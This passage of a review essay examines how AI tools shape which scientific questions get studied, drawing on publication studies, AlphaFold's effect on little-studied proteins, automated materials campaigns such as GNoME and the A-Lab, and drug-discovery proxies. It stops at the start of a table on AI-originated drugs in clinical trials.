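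To find the papers that used AI, Hao and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise them from titles and abstracts. The first training examples came from eight AI journals and conferences. The trained model then helped to identify other journals that publish mostly AI papers, which supplied examples for a second round of training. Twelve experts labelled a sample of 1,320 papers, with three experts for each paper. Against their labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 would mean that it found every AI paper and flagged no others. It mistook a geology paper about "deep" uncertainty for an AI paper. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the collection. It could not detect AI that authors used without mentioning it.

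Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But their papers, taken together, covered a narrower range of subjects. To measure this, Hao and colleagues used a model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects get similar lists. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field, calculated their average position and recorded the distance from there to the most distant paper, which they call the sample's knowledge extent. They did the same for 1,000 papers without AI and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The median knowledge extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines, and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

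Hao and colleagues also measured engagement, which is how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another. For example, five papers that cite an earlier one form ten pairs, and if one paper cites the other in three of those pairs, engagement is 30%. Engagement was 22% lower among papers that cite AI work. Hao and colleagues conclude that researchers gather in "lonely crowds" around a few popular results without building on one another's work, and so duplicate some of it.

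Both results have other possible explanations. Papers that cite an AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than papers that cite other papers. A widely useful tool would produce both that result and low engagement. For example, cancer researchers and plant biologists might both cite a program that counts cells in microscope images, but they have little reason to cite each other.

The smaller knowledge extent could come partly from shared vocabulary. AI papers describe their methods in similar terms, which may bring their lists of numbers closer together even if their questions are as varied as those of other papers. A 4.63% reduction in distance is a reduction of about 9% in squared distance. If differences in method make up a tenth of the squared distance among ordinary papers and almost disappear among AI papers, the distance would shrink by about this much without any narrowing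 of topics. Hao and colleagues got consistent results with a different distance formula, with fewer dimensions and with a second database, but none of these checks removes the shared vocabulary.

### Why AI papers cluster where data exist

The part of the study most relevant to measurability is its analysis of why AI use varies between topics. Hao and colleagues divided the papers into 1,883 topics and compared the share of AI papers in each with several possible causes.

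| Possible cause | Measure | Correlation with the share of AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of the topic | Average citations of its non-AI papers, and how far those papers displaced earlier work | Between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Funding priority | How often AI papers on the topic had funding, relative to the average | Between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Abundance of data | How often titles and abstracts contain words such as "data" and "dataset" | 0.24 for 1980–2014, 0.36 for 2015–2022, 0.43 from 2023 |

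They also considered whether AI papers form a separate body of research on topics that inherently suit AI. They rejected this idea because AI papers receive more citations from non-AI papers than from other AI papers. This comparison of counts is weak evidence, since more than 99% of papers don't use AI and would supply most of the citations in almost any case.

The correlation between data and AI use is the best large-scale evidence that AI-assisted science favors questions that are easier to study. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that the clearest AI breakthroughs cluster in fields with strong data infrastructure, such as structural biology and materials science. But even the highest correlation, 0.43, accounts for only about 18% of the variation in AI use between topics, and the correlation for the earliest period accounts for 6%.

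The measure of data is also crude, because an abstract can mention data even if the study used no large dataset. Hao and colleagues calculated a topic's impact from its non-AI papers only, but they don't describe doing the same when counting data words. AI papers often discuss datasets, so a topic with many AI papers may score as rich in data partly because of those papers. This effect would grow as AI use spreads, and could explain some of the rise from 0.24 to 0.43. Counting the words only in papers from before a topic's first use of AI would remove this effect.

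Data abundance also cannot easily explain the whole contraction. Hao and colleagues divided topics into ten tiers by the amount of data and found that AI papers covered less ground within every tier. They present this as a sign that the contraction is robust. It also means that something besides the choice of data-rich topics must contribute.

The near-zero correlation with impact means that AI papers were about as common in topics where other papers receive few citations as in topics where they receive many. This suggests that AI did not draw scientists mainly to trivial topics, but also that scientists did not direct the new tools to the topics their colleagues valued most. Citations are only a rough guide to importance, however.

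It is also reasonable to use a tool where it works best, and a correlation can't establish that scientists favoured data-rich topics more than they should have. Hao and colleagues compared breadth with success across 252 subfields. Knowledge extent, their measure of breadth, had almost no correlation with citations or with how far papers displaced earlier work. They conclude that diversity does no harm, but the result is also no evidence that narrower subfields do worse.

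### Whether AI caused the narrowing

Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI cover a narrower range of topics than other papers. They state in their summary that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that scientists study. But suppose a tenth of geologists already work on earthquake catalogues, which contain huge numbers of records, and only they take up AI. AI papers in geology will then cover fewer topics than the rest, even though nobody has changed topic.

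Hao and colleagues dealt with this problem in their analysis of careers. They matched scientists who took up AI in their third year with others who had similar citation records until then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were receiving about 24% more citations a year. The study reports no similar matched comparison of the topics the same scientists worked on before and after they adopted AI. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

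The small number of AI papers also limits the possible damage. Additional papers on a popular topic narrow the range of science as a whole only if the researchers who wrote them would otherwise have studied something else. Even if that were true of every AI paper, only 0.75% of the papers would have been on different topics, though the share of AI papers is growing quickly.

Most of the AI in the study also differs from automated research agents. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort examples into categories, and neural networks that classify images. These methods usually need data on the question being studied, whereas a language model can suggest a question on which no data exist. Hao and colleagues found the same patterns in papers published since 2023, but they call these results preliminary.

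More capable AI could have the opposite effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between known results. AI with a limited or moderate ability to do this makes work in well-understood areas easier, and scientists move towards incremental research. Only a sufficiently capable AI leads them to pursue more novel work. If this is correct, records of older tools are a poor guide to later ones, but the threshold comes from theory and nobody knows whether present systems have reached it.

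Later studies partly support the finding that AI-based research is narrower. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) examined 227 million works from 46 fields. It used a language model to extract the sentences about methods from each abstract, and then to decide whether those methods involved AI. This separates studies that use AI from studies that merely discuss it. AI-based research was again more concentrated in a few topics. It also received more citations, and journals retracted it more often in most fields. The two teams identified AI papers differently, which makes their agreement more useful, but both relied on the database OpenAlex and compared groups of papers.

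*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that, across 39 million papers, the range of ideas narrowed after the release of ChatGPT and papers made far fewer null claims, meaning claims that an effect or difference does not exist. In the same work, 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers, and none of the AI models proposed a null hypothesis unprompted. If scientists and models both avoid such hypotheses, they could neglect important questions, such as whether a common treatment fails to work. The timing alone doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the change in published papers. Evans also co-wrote the study of 41 million papers, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence.

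*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports evidence in the other direction. Research that adopted AI scored higher on citations and on two measures of novelty, one for new combinations of knowledge and one for new objects of study. The results may be compatible, because novelty is measured for each paper, while knowledge extent is measured across a group of papers. A thousand papers that each apply a neural network to a new type of medical scan could all count as novel combinations and still be close together in topic.

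### AlphaFold and little-studied proteins

Prediction tools allow a better test of cause and effect because a tool may suddenly make some questions easier to study while leaving others unchanged. The earlier example of Phaser, which drew biologists towards relatives of known proteins, suggests that such tools narrow research. Other tools may lead researchers to better targets. Clancy describes a 2023 study by Kao of projects that mapped the genes often mutated in various cancers. After a project linked a gene to a cancer, companies and researchers ran more clinical trials on that combination, and these trials were slightly more likely to succeed.

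AlphaFold2 is the most informative case. Determining a protein's structure by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predicted structures for free, while the rules for how biologists earn credit stayed much the same. If cost had been the main obstacle to studying proteins with no known structure, research should then have moved towards them.

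Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found such a shift in basic biology. Of about 570,000 important proteins, only 8% had an experimental structure before the predictions. The predictions added little for these and a great deal for the unsolved proteins, so Hill and Stein compared how the number of papers on each group changed. They excluded papers that report structures and counted those on other subjects, such as a protein's function or role in disease. By 2024, research on previously unsolved proteins had risen by 15–40% relative to research on solved ones, depending on the estimate, and the effect was largest near the end of the period. The new papers on unsolved proteins were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold. In one case, a predicted structure led biologists to the protein Tmem81, whose role in reproduction nobody had known, and helped them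 explain how sperm recognise egg cells in zebrafish.

The shift has not closed the gap in attention. Before AlphaFold, solved proteins had on average 9 to 18 times as many papers as unsolved ones. If an unsolved protein had one paper for every ten on a solved protein, a 25% increase would raise that to 1.25 for every ten.

Hill and Stein found no similar increase in early drug research, which they measured by laboratory tests of whether potential drugs bind to a protein. These data are noisy, and companies leave many of their tests unpublished. Three years may also be too short for an increase to appear, since biologists usually have to learn what a protein does before anyone tries to target it with a drug.

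The evidence on structural experiments is less consistent. In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) compared proteins by the share of their structure that AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. For proteins whose entire structure it predicts with high confidence, laboratories deposited 41% more experimental structures in the public archive, including 64% more follow-up structures of proteins already there. They didn't deposit more first structures of unsolved proteins, and these structures were closer to known proteins than before. Laboratories also deposited fewer structures from new protein families and more that show a protein in a different shape or attached to another molecule.

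These additional experiments may be valuable, because AlphaFold usually predicts one shape for a protein, while a drug designer may need to know its shape with a drug attached. Mohnen and Gans worry about the longer term, because the structures that laboratories deposit today will train later AI systems. A structure from an unfamiliar protein family could improve many future predictions, but the laboratory that pays for it receives little of that benefit.

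*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* reaches a more optimistic conclusion from 245,396 experimental structures. A long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2's release. The change was concentrated in studies that cite AlphaFold2 and in proteins with high-confidence predictions. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) similarly found that use of AlphaFold2 was associated with more unique structures, although these were less detailed in little-explored areas.

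The studies may disagree partly because they make different comparisons. A trend across the whole field can reflect other changes since 2021, such as better electron microscopes, while Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones over the same years. But this can't fully explain the disagreement, because the optimistic study finds the shift mainly among well-predicted proteins, where Mohnen and Gans find no increase in first structures.

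The studies agree on basic biology. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* also covers 248,191 papers that use structural knowledge, which increasingly examined understudied human genes and genes without experimental structures. This supports the hypothesis that automation can reduce neglect by making a hard measurement easier, at least for researchers who needed only a predicted structure. AlphaFold did not make it equally easy to confirm a first structure or test a drug, and the evidence of a shift is mixed for first structures and absent for drug testing. None of these studies measures how important the neglected proteins are, so some may have been neglected for good reason.

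AlphaFold also helps explain why older AI methods show a different pattern. Those methods mostly need data on the question under study, so scientists use them where data exist. AlphaFold supplied structural data, which most proteins lacked. It could do so only because biologists had spent decades determining about 130,000 structures, and few other fields have a comparable resource.

### Why laboratory work has gained less

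Publication records lag behind practice, so surveys and usage logs are a useful supplement. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions, analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, inventoried more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and surveyed 637 scientists. Scientists mostly used language models for general analysis, coding and writing, and specialised models for prediction, classification and generating data. They reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research.

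The gains were smaller where the work is physical. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time verifying the results. James Zou, who develops AI systems for biomedical research at Stanford, told Hall that so far laboratories can mainly automate some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories are also expensive, and there is little data for training models to simulate complex experiments.

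A growing backlog makes the choice of what to test more important. Suppose a laboratory can test 10 hypotheses a month, and AI increases its supply of new ones from 12 a month to 30. The share left untested rises from one in six to two in three. If the laboratory picks the hypotheses that are quickest to check, more of the slow ones will go untested than before, even though it can still test as many in total.

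Codreanu and colleagues report that scientists noticed a tilt towards safer questions. This is direct testimony about the choice of questions, but "safer" may mean more likely to succeed rather than easier to measure. The scientists also reported more insights from other fields, which suggests some broadening. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users. Google sells the tools in question, which gives more reason to doubt the reported time savings than the tilt towards safer questions, because that tilt reflects badly on its products.

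Language models also influence which questions scientists choose, before any testing begins. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate when they were exploring research directions. When developing a specific question, they typically supplied it themselves and asked for help refining or evaluating it. A model that favours measurable questions could therefore affect which directions scientists consider, even if they make the final choice. The messages alone don't show how often scientists follow the suggestions. Researchers could check by comparing the directions a model proposed with the projects the same scientists later published. Experts who don't know which ideas came from the model could rate both for importance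 and ease of measurement.

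## Automated materials campaigns: what was measured and what was left out

Researchers must give a self-driving laboratory a quantity to optimise before it can choose experiments. Reports of materials campaigns therefore show which properties researchers chose to measure, and comparing these with what a finished product needs shows what the researchers left out. The reports provide less evidence about the agents' own preferences, because most agents couldn't change the quantity.

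### What eight projects measured

The table below compares eight projects published between 2023 and 2026. They were chosen for variety and not at random, so they can illustrate omissions but can't show how common they are. GNoME, a crystal-prediction system from Google DeepMind, and the first A-Lab campaign are the oldest, and both led to well-known disputes. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (2025) and *Quantifying Perovskite Solar Cell Degradation via Machine Learning* (2026) are included because they automate slow tests. The other four are recent searches with different aims. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for battery electrolytes. *Self-Driving Laboratory Optimizes the Lower Critical Solution Temperature of Thermoresponsive Polymers* (2025) concerns the temperature at which a polymer separates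 from its solution, and NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) reports a search for catalysts. The last is the dye campaign described earlier.

| Project | Quantity optimised or measured | Time or scale | Who chose the quantity | Needed for use but outside the stated objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME, 2023 | Computed stability of crystals | Hours per calculation | Researchers | A way to make the crystal, any useful property, toxicity |
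| A-Lab, 2023 | Match between a product's X-ray pattern and the target compound | 58 targets in 17 days | Researchers | Any useful property, durability, cost |
| Polymers, 2025 | Temperature of separation from solution | One heating test per mixture | Researchers | Durability, toxicity |
| Battery prototypes, 2025 | Number of charging cycles a battery lasts | First 50 cycles of about half the prototypes | Researchers | Safety, manufacturing cost |
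| Battery electrolytes, 2026 | Ionic conductivity and purity of the crystal structure | 352 samples in 53 days | Researchers | Stability against electrodes, durability, large-scale manufacture |
| Catalysts, 2026 | Speed and selectivity of reactions | Hundreds of recipes and conditions | Researchers | Catalyst lifetime, toxicity |
| Dye, 2026 | Strength of the dye's signal | About half an hour per result | A researcher, by approving it in advance | Purification, toxicity, production at scale |
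| Solar cells, 2026 | Electrical output and light emission during ageing | Repeated tests at set intervals | Researchers | Toxicity, large-scale manufacture |

Developers normally examine promising candidates further, so they may later test a property that a campaign left out. The omission does the most harm when that property would have changed which candidates looked promising.

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a similar gap in laboratories that optimise materials. These laboratories can establish that a sample has a particular measured property, but they do not check whether that property predicts the one of scientific interest (predictive validity) or whether a conclusion holds outside the range they searched. Adding objectives helps only with measurable properties. For example, *Sustainable Materials Design With Multi‐Modal Artificial Intelligence* suggests that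 self-driving laboratories could include sustainability among their objectives "when measurable", which would still leave out environmental harms that have no convenient measure.

### Crystals chosen by computed stability

Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, used GNoME to look for stable crystals. In their calculations, a crystal is stable if no combination of competing compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. GNoME generated many of its candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy, and a slower quantum-mechanical calculation checked the most promising ones. The results became training data for the next round. The share of the network's selections that passed the check rose from less than 6% at the start to more than 80% after six rounds.

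The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to the compounds in earlier databases. Many of these were less stable than other new structures, which left 381,000 on the final list. Other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals by the time the paper appeared. This supports some of the predictions, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

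Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They picked ten entries at random from the list of stable structures and found a closely related known crystal for every one. They also counted about 42,000 entries (11% of the list) containing radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. Actinium is so scarce that a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it.

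These two problems have different causes. A chemical formula shows whether a compound contains actinium, so removing such compounds would have been easy, but the objective didn't require it. The frequent resemblance to known crystals is partly due to GNoME's use of easier calculations, which treat a crystal as if it were at absolute zero, with every atom in a fixed place. At the temperatures where chemists make most inorganic compounds, similar metals tend to mix at random, so a predicted crystal with two such metals in an ordered pattern may turn out to be a known compound with the metals mixed. Cheetham and Seshadri note that methods for calculating the effects of heat and mixing exist but take too much computing for a search of this size.

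Merchant and colleagues repeated some calculations with a more accurate method, and 84% of the crystals with two or three elements still came out as stable. That result supports their energy estimates, but it doesn't address mixing. According to Silicon Republic, DeepMind stands by all the claims in the paper. Cheetham and Seshadri also consider the approach sound and expect the list to contain some new compounds. Their main objection is that a compound becomes a material only when it does something useful, and the search didn't test for that.

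People can add some missing criteria after a search. Helix (2026) describes a team that removed compounds with rare or toxic elements from a set of AI predictions and chose six to make. The team has reported one new crystal, a compound of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. This kind of filtering works well for criteria that researchers can apply to a formula, but a formula doesn't show whether a compound will wear out quickly.

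### The dispute over the A-Lab's compounds

GNoME had left open whether a laboratory can make the predicted compounds, and the first A-Lab campaign took up that question. Software checked each product's X-ray pattern to see whether the target had formed, and changed the recipe if it had not. In November 2023 the A-Lab's team reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Two more followed with human help.

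Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined all 43 products and concluded that none was a new material. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which metals mix at random, not the ordered versions the original team had predicted. X-rays may not distinguish the two, because metals with similar numbers of electrons scatter X-rays almost equally. In other cases, a mixture of known compounds explained the X-ray pattern better than the target did.

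Leeman and colleagues argue that software should test whether known compounds, and not only the target, could explain a pattern. They also point out that chemical societies expect evidence of a new compound's elemental composition, which requires another instrument and usually a fairly pure sample.

The A-Lab team's definition of novelty added to the problem. A target counted as new if it appeared in the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystals, but not in the main database of known inorganic crystals. Like GNoME's calculations, the Materials Project leaves out disordered compounds, in which metals are randomly mixed. The other database lacks many of them, so the team could easily miss a known version of a target.

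Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction* about two years later. They explained that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive from X-ray data alone. They also removed a compound that they had mistakenly included in the training data.

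In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues concede much of the argument about novelty, but they maintain that the platform identified its product correctly in 36 cases. Leeman and colleagues think it misidentified most of its products. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* adds evidence on novelty from an automated comparison with the database of known structures. The comparison found crystals with a similar geometry for all 43 compounds, and two of the 43 were already in the database with the same composition. Compounds with similar geometry can still differ in composition, and one of the A-Lab's compounds contains indium where its closest match has gallium. But the matches suggest that the campaign stayed close to known chemistry.

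The A-Lab studied the question its team had set, but its evidence was too weak to answer it. Better analysis or a second type of measurement could have helped, but more syntheses would not have, because each one would have produced the same kind of X-ray pattern.

### Conductivity and the ranking of battery electrolytes

The search for solid electrolytes shows how omitting a property can change which candidates look best. A solid electrolyte has to conduct lithium ions, survive contact with both electrodes and be practical to manufacture.

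Conductivity is the easiest of these to optimise because it is a property of one material and a laboratory can measure it with one electrical test, repeated on each new powder. In the laboratory that Fei and colleagues built, a press squeezes a powder sample between two steel rods, an instrument applies an alternating voltage, and the response gives the conductivity. However, Bisht and colleagues warn that some measured conductivities reflect the shape of the sample more than the material.

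Stability at an interface depends on the electrolyte, the electrode it touches, the voltage and the time in contact. To test it, researchers usually have to build a battery cell and charge and discharge it many times, because a slow reaction may do little visible harm at first. They also need to test combinations of materials, so 100 electrolytes and five electrode materials give them 100 conductivities to measure but 500 interfaces.

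Manufacturing is even harder to assess in a small laboratory. A successful powder sample doesn't show whether a factory can produce the material in thin, uniform layers at an acceptable price. The compounds that Fei and colleagues studied also react with traces of moisture, so the robots worked in a sealed box filled with nitrogen, and a factory would need to keep the material dry too.

Leaving out stability matters because conductivity and stability often conflict. Cheetham and Seshadri explain that "soft" negative ions, such as telluride and iodide, let lithium pass easily but tend to break down at battery voltages. "Hard" ones, such as oxide and fluoride, resist breakdown but bind lithium strongly, which usually limits conductivity. Merchant and colleagues identified 528 promising lithium conductors among GNoME's crystals. Cheetham and Seshadri object that the examples in the paper contain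 soft ions, which makes them "somewhat pointless" as solid electrolytes.

An example with invented numbers shows how strongly this conflict can affect a ranking. Suppose conductivity and stability each follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of −0.5, and a laboratory picks one of 1,000 candidates.

| How the laboratory picks | Average conductivity | Average stability | Chance that stability is above average |
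|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Highest conductivity | 3.24 | −1.62 | 3% |
| Highest sum of conductivity and stability | 1.62 | 1.62 | 97% |

Choosing candidates by conductivity alone gives much lower stability than choosing at random, and the gap grows as the search gets larger. With a million candidates, the best conductor has an average stability of −2.43. In the earlier model, where the proxy was weakly but positively correlated with the true value, testing more candidates never lowered the expected true value. When the correlation is negative, more testing improves the measured property and worsens the omitted one.

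Measuring conductivity first can still be sensible. If a poor conductor is useless however stable it is, a quick conductivity test avoids building cells for most candidates. The laboratory can then test the stability of every candidate that conducts well enough. But if it keeps only the few best conductors, it selects the candidates most likely to fail later.

Researchers can also account for stability when they choose which materials to search. Fei and colleagues limited their campaign to lithium chlorides with the spinel crystal structure, partly because earlier work had found high stability and promising conductivity in this family. Their objective omitted stability, but the choice of family had already excluded many unstable materials.

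Stability can still vary within a family. One of Merchant and colleagues' screening rules excluded transition metals. Many of these metals gain and lose electrons easily, which can make an electrolyte react or leak current. The agents in the spinel campaign concentrated on combinations containing iron or manganese, both transition metals, because these tended to conduct better. The two teams could therefore rank the same compound very differently. The spinel campaign's best conductor also contains scandium, an expensive metal, but the objective included no penalty for price.

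### Laboratories that automated slow or difficult tests

The work on perovskite solar cells automates a durability test. Perovskites are a family of crystals that convert light into electricity efficiently, but cells made from them can degrade quickly. The test equipment keeps the cells at 30 °C and can photograph up to 32 of them in one image. At set intervals it records their electrical output, then photographs the light they emit under blue light and under an applied voltage. The images can show where a cell is damaged.

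Automation saves the labour of repeated measurements, and testing many cells together yields more data from the same wait, but the cells don't age any faster. The tests at 30 °C also provide little information about cells on a hot roof. The system measures the ageing of existing cells and doesn't choose new ones to make.

*Discovery Learning* shortens battery testing by predicting how long a battery will last. Its software chose some prototypes to test, then predicted the lifetimes of all the designs using data from those prototypes' first 50 charging cycles, physical knowledge and data from older batteries. The test data came from 123 large batteries that a manufacturer had developed and tested over five years. With measurements from 51% of the prototypes, the predictions of average lifetime had an error of 7.2%.

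If every battery lasted 1,000 cycles, testing them all to the end would take about 39 times as many cycles. An error of 7.2% is small enough to distinguish a design that lasts 1,000 cycles from one that lasts 1,500, but not from one that lasts 1,030.

The prediction is itself a proxy, and a new type of battery might fail for a reason that doesn't show up in the first 50 cycles. There is some evidence that the method works on unfamiliar designs, since it was tested on batteries with more than 20 times the capacity of the small cylindrical ones that supplied its older data. But those smaller batteries were still lithium-ion, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for a different chemistry.

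Other projects have automated parts of manufacturing research. University of Liverpool's *Meet the indefatigable mobile robotic process chemist!* describes a mobile robot for process chemistry, the laborious stage at which companies turn a laboratory recipe for a drug or pesticide into a production method. The robot moves between instruments that make, purify and analyse larger batches. King cites automated systems that react chemicals as they flow through tubes and optimise yield, process intensity and scale-up together. King also describes Fast-Cat, a laboratory that maps the trade-offs between competing goals for a catalyst instead of identifying a single best result. Users can see how much of one property they would lose by improving another, but only for properties that the laboratory measures.

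The spinel campaign made a difficult measurement easier. According to Fei and colleagues, earlier automated laboratories for this kind of powder chemistry worked in open air, so they could study only compounds that air doesn't damage. That excluded many chlorides and sulphides, including promising battery materials. The sealed laboratory removed this restriction. The earlier laboratories neglected air-sensitive compounds because of their equipment, and changing the software that chose the experiments would not have corrected this.

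These projects are evidence that automation does not always have to favour quick and convenient tests. They are weaker evidence that it will correct the bias on its own, because in each case people first decided that the difficult property was worth measuring and then built equipment to measure it.

### What the agents decided for themselves

The spinel campaign shows agents' own choices most clearly, because agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed 263 of the 352 samples. Researchers designed the first 77 samples and later added 12 by hand. One agent looked for surprising results and proposed experiments to explain them. Another looked for patterns across all the data and applied them to new combinations of metals. Late in the campaign, a version of the second agent chose from a list produced by Bayesian optimisation.

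All the agents could choose compositions, and the one that investigated surprises could also change the heating temperature. None could order a durability test or build a battery cell, so the lack of such tests is not evidence of measurability bias in the agents. The agents also had little opportunity to favour quicker or easier experiments, since every sample went through much the same mixing, heating and measurement. Heating was the slowest step, averaging 21 hours per cycle, but one furnace could heat up to six samples together if they needed the same temperature programme.

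Within these limits, the search was fairly broad. The campaign tried 124 of the 171 possible pairs of metals, although the researchers' samples included some of these. The agent that looked for surprises also returned to disappointing results. The researchers had made a compound of lithium, manganese, scandium and chlorine that conducted poorly, apparently because the ingredients had not fully reacted. The agent raised the temperature in steps, and a closely related composition became the campaign's best conductor, with about three times the conductivity of the original compound.

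It is less clear that the agents improved with experience. Fei and colleagues report success rates of 1.33% for the agents' first 75 samples and 5.33% for their last 75, or one success and four. Five successes divided at random between two equal groups would split at least this unevenly more than a third of the time.

One episode shows how instructions can determine what an agent pursues. A mixture containing manganese, iron, yttrium and indium conducted unusually well, but 15–30% of it was another crystalline compound. The agent suggested that this impurity might explain part of the high conductivity, since the two compounds it was most likely to be were both known fast conductors. But researchers had told the agents to prioritise spinels, so the agents spent several experiments trying to remove the impurity. They never managed to remove it while keeping the conductivity high, and Fei and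 colleagues now think the impurity was probably responsible.

An agent free to look for any good electrolyte might have studied the impurity instead. Little was lost, because chemists already knew that these compounds conduct well. But if the impurity had been unfamiliar, the same instruction could have led the agents to treat a discovery as a defect. The researchers' objective would have caused that, not a preference in the agents.

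The available instruments also limited what the agents could learn. The agents often explained differences in conductivity by how metal atoms were arranged in the crystal, but the laboratory couldn't check these explanations with only X-ray and conductivity measurements. Leeman and colleagues had identified much the same weakness in the first A-Lab campaign. Fei and colleagues recommend adding other measurements and having agents defer to people when the agents are uncertain.

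Other recent work gives language models a larger part in forming explanations. *LLM-Guided Open Hypothesis Learning from Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy Experiments* (2026), for example, applies them to experiments with a microscope that scans a surface with a fine tip. An agent with a wider choice of hypotheses can still test them only with the measurements its instrument provides. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Autonomous scientific discovery* that people will remain central to framing problems while AI explores and optimises. If so, researchers' choice of objective will continue to matter more than any bias in the agent.

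The researchers may have started with conductivity because it was a sensible first filter, or because they gave too little weight to properties that are hard to test. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to estimate how much an earlier stability test would have improved the final choice and compare that with the resources the test would have required. The campaign reports don't describe the value of the measurements that researchers skipped.

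A laboratory could check the agents for bias by adapting the pricing experiment proposed earlier. It would offer them a quick conductivity test and a slow battery test, then score them on how well their final choice performs in a working battery.

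## Automated drug discovery campaigns: what was measured and what was left out

A materials laboratory can find out within months whether a promising electrolyte works in a battery. Drug developers wait much longer to learn whether a drug helps patients live longer or feel better, so in the meantime they rely on a series of quicker measurements, each a proxy for the ones that follow.

### From simulated binding to patients

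Most drugs work by attaching to a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and changing what it does. Once a company picks a target, software simulates how tightly candidate molecules would bind to it. In a biochemical test, chemists mix a real molecule with the purified protein and measure how well it binds or how much it reduces the protein's activity. Cell tests check whether the molecule changes how living cells behave. Animal tests check whether it relieves an artificial version of the disease and whether it is toxic. Trials in people follow in three phases. Phase I checks safety in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. Phase II is the first serious test of whether the drug helps patients, and Phase III repeats that test in a much larger group.

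| Measurement | Typical cost | Typical time | Chance of later approval for a drug that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated binding | Cents to a few dollars per compound | Seconds to hours | Below 8% |
| Biochemical test | A few dollars per compound | Days | Below 8% |
| Cell test | Tens of dollars per compound | Days to weeks | Below 8% |
| Animal tests | Thousands of dollars for a small study, millions for a full safety programme | Weeks to more than a year | 8% |
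| Phase I trial | $3.4 million | 2.3 years | 15% |
| Phase II trial | $8.6 million | 3.6 years | 52% |
| Phase III trial | $21.4 million | 3.3 years | 91% |

The laboratory costs are order-of-magnitude estimates and exclude making the compound, which often costs more than testing it. The trial costs are medians from *How much do clinical trials cost?* (Martin et al., 2017). The trial durations and success rates come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US trade group, and cover 2011 to 2020. The last column is the product of the success rates of the remaining steps.

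That column is only a rough guide to predictive validity, because companies drop some drugs for commercial reasons and regulators approve others on surrogate endpoints. Even so, success in Phase II multiplies a drug's chance of approval by about 3.5, from 15% to 52%, while success in either of the other phases less than doubles it. A molecule that binds tightly, changes cells, helps mice and leaves volunteers unharmed still has only about a one in seven chance of approval, and none of those results establishes that its target matters much in human disease.

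Automation has cut costs most in the stages at the top of the table, where software designs molecules and robots test them. These stages also produce large amounts of data. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes a project in which ten drug companies trained a shared model on more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements from 40,000 assays (standardised laboratory tests). The companies' predictions improved only modestly.

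Trials have not sped up in the same way. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that total development times grew in 2025 and matched the longest of the past decade, partly because enrolling patients took longer. The median Phase II trial costs $8.6 million, which would buy 8.6 million tests at a dollar each. If automation cuts the price of a test to ten cents, the same money buys 86 million tests, so evidence from patients becomes relatively more expensive even if the price of a trial stays the same.

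### How AI-originated drugs fare in trials

Jayatunga and colleagues at the consultancy BCG produced the best-known count of trial results. They found 75 compounds from AI-focused companies that had entered clinical testing since 2015, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives similar figures from PitchBook, an investment data firm. Roland describes the newest comparison, by the IQVIA Institute, which covers small companies over the most recent three years.

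| Source of the count | AI-originated, Phase I | AI-originated, Phase II | Conventional drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
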